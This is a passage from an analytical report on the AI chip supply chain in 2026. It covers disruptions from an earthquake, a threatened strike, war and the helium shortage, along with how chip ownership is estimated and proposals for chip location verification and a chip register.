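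TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, provides the best recent record of a recovery. A magnitude-7.1 earthquake nearby on 28 July 2026 killed at least 13 people and forced TSMC to evacuate the plant. It restarted the same evening (Mint's *Japan's quake shakes Kumamoto, the city anchoring TSMC's ₹1.91 lakh crore expansion*) but was not fully back to normal until about 4 August (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026)). Even when a building is sound, engineers have to recalibrate machines that work to within nanometres. Focus Taiwan's *Japan quake seen having limited impact on TSMC Q3 revenue* (2026) reports an estimate that a week's halt would cost only $14 million.

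That figure is small because the Kumamoto plant makes older kinds of chips, mostly for cars and electronics. A week-long shutdown of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines in Tainan would cost far more. The earthquake also stopped two factories owned by Tokyo Electron, a major maker of chipmaking equipment, until the next day.

### The strike that Samsung avoided

In May 2026, more than 48,000 Samsung workers, nearly 40% of the company's workforce in South Korea, were due to strike for 18 days. Most worked in memory chips. They wanted Samsung to set aside 15% of operating profit for bonuses and remove the cap on payouts, partly because SK hynix had already agreed to remove its own cap (Liu and Seo, 2026, *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company*).

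In *A Samsung factory strike may push DRAM and NAND prices even higher*, Kundu relays estimates that the strike would have cut the world's DRAM supply by 3–4%. After an 18-day stoppage, Samsung would have needed another two to three weeks to reset its cleanrooms and recalibrate its tools, for a total of about 36 days of lost production. The estimates are consistent with a total shutdown, since Samsung has about 38% of the DRAM market, and 38% of 36 days' output is 3.7% of a year's supply. For HBM, where Samsung's share was 33% in the second quarter, the same shutdown would have removed about 12 days of world output.

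A total shutdown was unlikely, though. After a rally on 23 April, the union reported that memory production fell by 18.4% and foundry production by 58.1% during that night's shift. Segye Ilbo's *삼성 노조 “결의대회 하루 만에 파운드리 생산 58% 급감”* attributes the difference to memory lines being more automated. If memory output had fallen by 18.4% for all 18 days, Samsung would have lost a little over three days of memory production, plus recovery time. The union had an incentive to overstate the drop, but it also planned to call out the staff who run the plants' safety systems, which could have forced a wider stop.

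The two sides reached a deal hours before the strike was due to begin. Samsung agreed to remove the bonus cap and set aside 10.5% of the chip division's profits. More than 80% of voters in the largest union approved the deal, according to Jacobs's *Samsung averts strike with $340,000 bonuses for semiconductor workers*.

The dispute could return in the 2027 pay talks. South Korea's labour ministry has since issued guidance that unions may not strike over bonuses fixed as a share of profit, but the union's leader told parliament in October that companies and unions could still negotiate over them (Kwon (2026), in *[2026 국감] 최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐*). At SK hynix, production workers rejected a pay deal by 25 votes before accepting a revised one in September (Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix union approves revised pay deal after 25-vote rejection*).

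Strikes outside the chip companies can also slow chipmakers down. In June a walkout by concrete-truck drivers disrupted construction at major chip plants in South Korea (Chen, 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*). A strike like that doesn't reduce current output, but it can delay the plants that are supposed to end the shortage.

### What the Iran war did to Gulf data centres

The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Gulf countries that host American bases. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider.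 Several Emirati banks reported disruption.

AWS divides each region into zones, which are separate groups of data centres with their own power and cooling, so that a region can survive the loss of one. The March attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which put the whole region out of service. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026)), but by then the region had been down for months.

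In September AWS gave up on restoring its Bahrain region and one of the UAE zones (Reuters, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). Most customers had moved their work elsewhere in time, but some data is permanently lost (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). AWS is replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

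Amazon's statements do not list the hardware it lost, so it is unclear whether that included any AI chips. The effect on plans for new sites is clearer. After Iran threatened Stargate UAE in April, the UAE began planning smaller, hardened sites, which may be partly underground, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the 5-gigawatt campus but had still not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

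A direct hit on an AI campus would be disastrous for its owner but would have little effect on the chip supply. All the chips covered by G42's first approval amount to less than two days of Nvidia's sales. Replacing the building would take a year or more, and investors might not want to pay for a second one in the same place.

### Helium and gas

The war also hit chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan through their supplies of helium. Chip plants use helium to cool wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive chemicals, and they have no good substitute for it. Producers get it from natural gas, and in 2025 Qatar supplied about a third of the world's total, 63 million of 190 million cubic metres. Strikes stopped production at Qatar's Ras Laffan complex at the start of March, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked the way out. (Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage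 is a direct threat* dates the first strike to 28 February, while other reports give 2 March.)

South Korea and Taiwan were both badly exposed to the Qatari helium shutdown. South Korea imported 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Taiwan got nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

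Spot prices for helium tripled. The American supplier Airgas told a customer to expect no more than half its normal monthly amount, plus a surcharge, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. But no chip plant is known to have shut for lack of helium. SK hynix said there was "almost no chance" that the shortage would affect it, and a chemist who follows the market had heard of no closures by early November (Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026)). TSMC said in March that it expected no notable effect. Both chipmakers were giving their own assurances, and neither has published how many weeks of helium it holds.

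Chipmakers got through the disruption by drawing on their helium stocks and buying from the US. The American share of Taiwan's imports of helium and similar gases rose from under 4% in 2025 to almost 60% in the first half of 2026, according to 张. China made other supplies harder to find with a temporary export ban of its own (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The US supply is also vulnerable, because most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

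Much of the lost helium could return if ships could pass freely. Qatar said the damage itself would cut its annual helium exports by 14%, or about 9 million cubic metres, which is less than 5% of world supply. It has not said how badly the strikes damaged its helium equipment. On 5 December its energy minister said the damaged gas units would restart around the middle of 2029 (Cabral, 2026, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*).

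Natural gas also matters because it fuels power stations in South Korea and Taiwan. Qatar was on course to export 3.3 million tonnes of liquefied gas in November, about half its pre-war level, mostly in tankers that switch off their tracking signals (The National's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026)). It has suspended some long-term contracts with South Korean buyers but still sends some cargoes there. The published figures cover tankers and contracts, so they do not show whether any chip plant in either country paid more for power or cut production as a result.

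### A blockade of Taiwan

The two best-known estimates of the cost of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan are several years old. In December 2022 Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity a year at risk, including about $1.6 trillion in revenue that companies would lose without Taiwanese chips. Rhodium assumed that the blockade would stop all Taiwan's trade, and did not count sanctions or a military response. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a blockade would cut global output by about 5%, or roughly $5 trillion, in the first year. Its higher figure includes tariffs and sanctions between China and the West, shipping disruption, falling financial markets and the loss of chips. Bloomberg put the cost of a war at about $10 trillion.

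Neither estimate reflects the AI spending of 2026. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October, and nearly all its advanced GPUs are packaged in Taiwan. At that rate, a six-month halt would delay about $215 billion of sales and 3.5 to 4.8 million GPUs, enough to fill roughly 10 to 13 gigawatts of data centres. A blockade would also trap American-made dies and Korean memory stacks sent to Taiwan for packaging.

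Finished GPUs travel by air, so some might still get out during a blockade by sea alone, but the chip plants would still depend on imported fuel. Taiwan generates nearly half its electricity from imported gas, and in 2025 its rules required suppliers to hold only about 11 days' worth. Experience at Hormuz suggests that some shipments get through a blockade, but Qatar took nine months to restore its gas exports to half their old level, and chip plants run poorly on half their usual electricity.

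### Plants outside Taiwan and South Korea

Chipmakers are building elsewhere, mostly in the US, with help from subsidies and under threat of tariffs.

| Project | What it will do | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, second plant | 3-nanometre processor wafers | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Advanced packaging | 2027 or 2028 |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, second plant | 3-nanometre processor wafers | 2028 |
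| SK hynix, Indiana | HBM stacking and packaging | Second half of 2028 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | Advanced processors for other companies | Originally 2024, later 2026 |

In early December 2026, TSMC's Arizona site still produced none of the company's 3-nanometre chips and did none of its CoWoS packaging. TSMC said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond, but gave no date. It also plans two packaging plants there.

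Packaging is spreading to more companies faster than to more countries. Based on forecasts by UBS and DIGITIMES, ASE would have between 20% and 28% of the two companies' combined capacity with TSMC at the end of 2027. ASE's capacity would help if a fire or a strike stopped one of TSMC's packaging sites, but it would help much less in a blockade of Taiwan, because most of it is there too.

Samsung's Texas plant gives chip designers a second foundry in the US. Its largest announced customer is Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 for its own AI chips. Nvidia has not announced any GPU production there.

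If every project opens on time, the US could make and package a GPU like Rubin in late 2028. It would still depend on South Korea, because SK hynix's planned Indiana plant would stack memory dies made in its Korean plants. TSMC is building its other new 3-nanometre plant in Kumamoto, and the July earthquake stopped its first plant there.

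## How do outsiders know where the chips are?

No public register lists the world's AI chips. Nvidia knows which companies it ships to, and cloud companies know what runs in their own buildings, but they publish little more than totals and broad categories. Outsiders rely on company accounts, trade statistics, satellite images, licence records and leaks.

### What each source misses

Outsiders can best estimate how many chips exist from company accounts, because Nvidia has to report its revenue. But the accounts don't reliably show where the chips are, because Nvidia can bill a customer in one country and ship to another, as it does through its Singapore subsidiary.

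Nvidia also reports revenue by type of customer, but it changes the categories. In mid-2025 it attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to "large cloud service providers", and in the quarter to January 2026 slightly over half to "hyperscalers", the largest data-centre owners. Epoch AI takes the second category to include Meta, which has no cloud business and had been buying about 13% of Nvidia's chips. On that reading, the biggest customers' share, counting Meta both times, fell from about 60% to just over 50%.

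Trade statistics can reveal shipments routed through a third country, but servers that a smuggler has falsely declared may be recorded in the wrong category. Research into company ownership fills some of this gap. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, mapped the corporate structure behind a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips.

Satellite images show roofs, cooling units and power plants, but not what is inside, which led Epoch AI to overestimate the running capacity at Abilene. The error also affected its check on its estimate of Oracle's purchases. The check assumed that Abilene held about 100,000 GPUs by September 2025, around half of what Oracle had bought that year. Based on Epoch AI's own dates for the buildings, Abilene held 50,000, or about a quarter. The purchase estimate may still be right, but the check supports it less well. Small sites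 are even harder to spot, because 750 H100s, enough to reach BIS's threshold for renting to Chinese companies, draw only about one megawatt.

Licence records show what BIS permitted, which can be very different from what was shipped, as with the H200s it approved for China. The UAE's approved entities need no licence, so their purchases don't appear in these records.

Court cases and leaks give the firmest evidence about particular shipments, but nobody knows what fraction of the trade they cover. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

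Published AI models may also hold evidence of which chips they were trained on. Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher who linked four Chinese labs' models to Blackwell chips, argues that a model's starting weights follow a pattern that depends on the GPU, and that traces of this pattern survive training (quoted in Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier*, 2026). If he is right, the method identifies the type of chip but not where it is or who owns it, and only for models with public weights.

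### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Epoch AI estimates total chip sales, then divides them among owners. Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign because nearly all of them stay with the company that designed them. Nvidia's are harder, and Epoch AI uses a different method for each kind of customer.

Epoch AI relies mostly on financial analysts to estimate the large cloud companies' share of Nvidia's chips. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data-centre products made up about 88% of that revenue in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that Microsoft bought nothing else, which puts its share of data-centre sales at a little over 21% (19 ÷ 0.88). Epoch AI then checks these shares against what each company spent on buildings and equipment. Meta's estimated 11% share would have meant that Nvidia's part of Meta's spending shrank in 2025,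 during a rush to build AI data centres, so Epoch AI raised the estimate to about 13%.

It also corrects for discounts. If customers who buy half the chips pay 10% less than everyone else, their share of chips is about 6% larger than their share of revenue (0.95 ÷ 0.90).

Epoch AI uses the electricity capacity that CoreWeave publishes to estimate that the company owned about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, the chips in use would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. For xAI, Epoch AI uses the capacity of the company's Memphis data centres. This probably understates how many chips xAI owned, because a company can have chips for weeks before a building is ready for them.

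About a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia's chips is listed under "other" owners, mainly smaller cloud companies. Most smuggled chips are probably counted in this group, because smugglers tend to go through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies.

### What the count found

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In its April 2026 newsletter, Epoch had put their share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The revision is roughly half as large as the rise, so the rise is more certain than the exact share.

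Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Google first among owners of AI chips, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. That is a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or somewhat more than a million, and their share had been falling.

The 5% figure for China's share leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggled chips are already in the world total under other owners' names, so counting them as China's raises its share without changing the total. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would raise China's share to between 8% and 9%, and the full range of its estimates would give roughly 7% to 13%.

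Companies also use chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, more than all Chinese companies owned, but owned very little hardware. Anthropic used about 1.2 million, also mostly rented.

Estimates also depend on the unit. Epoch AI converts chips by their speed at 8 bits, so a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s. By TPP, the measure in US export rules, it counts as about 3.75. Huawei's chips count at their rated speed, although they may do less in practice.

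### Why another estimate gives China 15%

*The AI Weekly* (February 2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, stated that the US "currently controls about 75%" of the leading AI computing power and put China's share at 15%. These shares match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 computing clusters from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI also publishes the study's data.

Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* covers only reported clusters, which it estimates held 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance in March 2025. Chinese clusters made up 15% of the sample's performance, so they held only about 1.5% to 3% of the world total. China's true share could have been 5% or 15%, depending on how much of each country's capacity went unreported. Epoch AI considered the sample broadly representative, but it has since retired the dataset.

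The study also assigns each cluster to the country where it stands, while the ownership count assigns chips to their owner's country. A Chinese company's cluster in Malaysia counts as Malaysian in the study and Chinese in the ownership count. This probably explains little of the gap, because most chips that Chinese companies own are in China. Timing explains more of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, and the US blocked even the H20 for part of 2025.

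| Estimate | What it counts | Date | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Estimated sales, by owner | End of 2025 | 71% for five companies | Just over 5% |
| The same, with smuggled chips assigned to China | Estimated sales, by owner | End of 2025 | – | 7–13% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Reported clusters, by location | Spring 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

The two counts are much closer for the US. Adding CoreWeave and xAI to the five largest owners brings the share held by American companies to about 78%, close to the 75% located in the US in the cluster count.

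Aqib Zakaria estimates in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that the US had more than 30 million H100-equivalents by October 2026. He estimates that China had about a million from Chinese-designed chips and almost another million through remote access, but he calls everyone's numbers "hazy". Imported Nvidia chips would add to China's total, which may be why ChinaTalk's other estimate of it is 2.8 million.

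### What governments can check

In 2025 Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had "no reliable way" to know where chips ended up after their first export. BIS has since shifted more of the work to companies through the customer checks in its November 2026 rule. But the sellers who run these checks want the sale and gain nothing by looking harder. A shell company with clean papers can pass.

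Inspectors can count the hardware themselves. In the UAE, the US already has a BIS officer and G42's monitoring system to build on. Inspectors don't need to see every rack. If an operator declares 1,000 racks but has sold 50 of them, an inspector who picks 60 at random from the declared list has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This works only if the operator doesn't know in advance which racks the inspector will pick and has no time to borrow replacements.

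Video inspections are cheaper than site visits but easier to fake, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. IAPS suggests using automatic location checks to decide which sites to visit.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Malaysia could then check each figure against the other. A data centre that declares 10,000 B300s should draw up to about 28 megawatts, including cooling. If it draws only 10 megawatts, the chips may be idle or somewhere else. But this check would not reveal a hidden Chinese tenant if the operator had the number of chips it declared.

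### Checking location from the chip itself

In delay-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, so the server knows which chip answered. Because a signal cannot travel faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be.

Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur messages a chip and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km and cannot be in China. An operator can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer, so a slow reply doesn't show where the chip is.

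IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the data centres just across the strait in Johor. The method also cannot show who is using a chip, so it does not address the renting of chips.

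The method cannot locate chips during shipping and storage, when much of the smuggling happens, because a crated chip cannot respond. Chips that smugglers keep offline will not respond either, but a chip's failure to ever respond is a reason to inspect it.

A location check that relies on a chip's secret key is vulnerable because someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key, then use a device in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each GPU by small physical quirks in its hardware instead. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

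Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a program that customers install on their servers to send data about their GPUs to Nvidia's cloud. Customers can use it to show BIS which chips they have and where. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) based outside the US. The requirement covered just over 100,000 GPUs, less than a week of Nvidia's sales, and Nvidia gave no start date or penalty for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool runs on Hopper chips but can confirm the identity only of Blackwell and Rubin ones. This means a weaker check for the H100s and H200s at the centre of many smuggling cases, although researchers have demonstrated delay-based verification on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is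 the new export control battleground*.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require checks like these for advanced chips sent abroad. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 allows a year and a wider choice of methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the methods as inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip.

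Because Commerce may choose, the law could take effect without any chip reporting its position. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill also calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, so smugglers would have time to prepare. The final text, which Congress had not published by 4 December, may differ.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Two weeks after the association's statement, Nvidia decided to impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign customers, which supports Foster's account, at least for newer chips.

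Nvidia opposes putting backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the Chip Security Act, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids all three. But the sentence it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that could hinder the chip, such as a kill switch, and does not ban those mechanisms.

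The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also warns that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that run on the chips. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) makes a similar argument. The risk depends heavily on the method. A signed reply to a timing message exposes little, whereas software that reports to a central service gives attackers a target. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is software of that kind, so the company has already accepted some of this risk, though its customers abroad may not want to. Beijing cited security risks when it turned against Nvidia's H20 chip.

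Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October that the known diversion of chips was "a drop in the ocean" next to the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026, in Spanish). Epoch AI's figures contradict this. Its lowest estimate of smuggling is about 290,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three-quarters of the 400,000 it thinks China has bought legally from Nvidia since 2022.

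The Act would let officials find a smuggled chip but not turn it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to confirm it had a valid licence before connecting. A chip that stops working without permission is close to what Nvidia means by a kill switch, so it would no longer be enough to reply to Nvidia that the current bill doesn't require one.

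### A register for limits on AI training

Some researchers want to use the same tools to verify an international agreement limiting the size of AI models anyone may train. Training large models takes many chips, and nearly all the leading ones depend on three memory makers and one foundry. If those companies recorded every chip they helped to make, inspectors could start with a nearly complete list instead of searching the world for hidden data centres.

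The register would work like a set of accounts. Each B300 needs eight HBM stacks, so the memory makers' deliveries limit how many B300s TSMC can package. Every stack would have to be recorded as installed in a registered GPU, held in stock or scrapped. Each owner would then report sales, moves and retirements, and inspectors would check samples of the hardware against the register.

How accurate the register must be depends on how many missing chips would let a country break a treaty's limit on training. The computation used to train a model is roughly the number of chips, times their speed, times the share of that speed they achieve, times the training time. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of full speed would do about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations in 90 days. If a treaty set its limit at 10²⁶, a country could break it in that time with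 about 32,000 H100s missing from the register.

Slightly misreporting a factory's yield could hide that many. In the earlier example of one month's production, TSMC starts 1,020,000 packages and 95% of them work. If a packaging plant reported 94% and kept the difference, it would have 10,200 unregistered B300s, equal to about 26,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. It would pass the equivalent of 32,000 H100s in less than six weeks. Inspectors would therefore need to see the scrap, as well as yield figures that chipmakers guard closely.

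Existing chips are a bigger obstacle, because states starting a register today would have to find the chips that factories have already sold. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggling into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about 40 times the number needed to break the limit. States could wait for old chips to wear out or become too slow to matter, but that would take years.

China would also have to open its own chip supply chain to inspection, including SMIC, CXMT and Huawei. A register that left out these companies would bind every country except China, the one most able to evade it. Washington would have to give inspectors the same access to American data centres, whose owners keep what runs there secret.

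A chip register would also have to define which chips count as AI chips. If it covered only the most powerful ones, it would miss the RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies have ordered by the million, but covering every graphics card would make it much harder to maintain.

Even a perfect register would only count chips. The same racks can be used to answer users' questions one month and to train a model over the limit the next. To tell the difference, inspectors would need trustworthy records of what the chips computed, or devices that monitor the traffic between racks. Either method would have to avoid exposing the owner's models and data.
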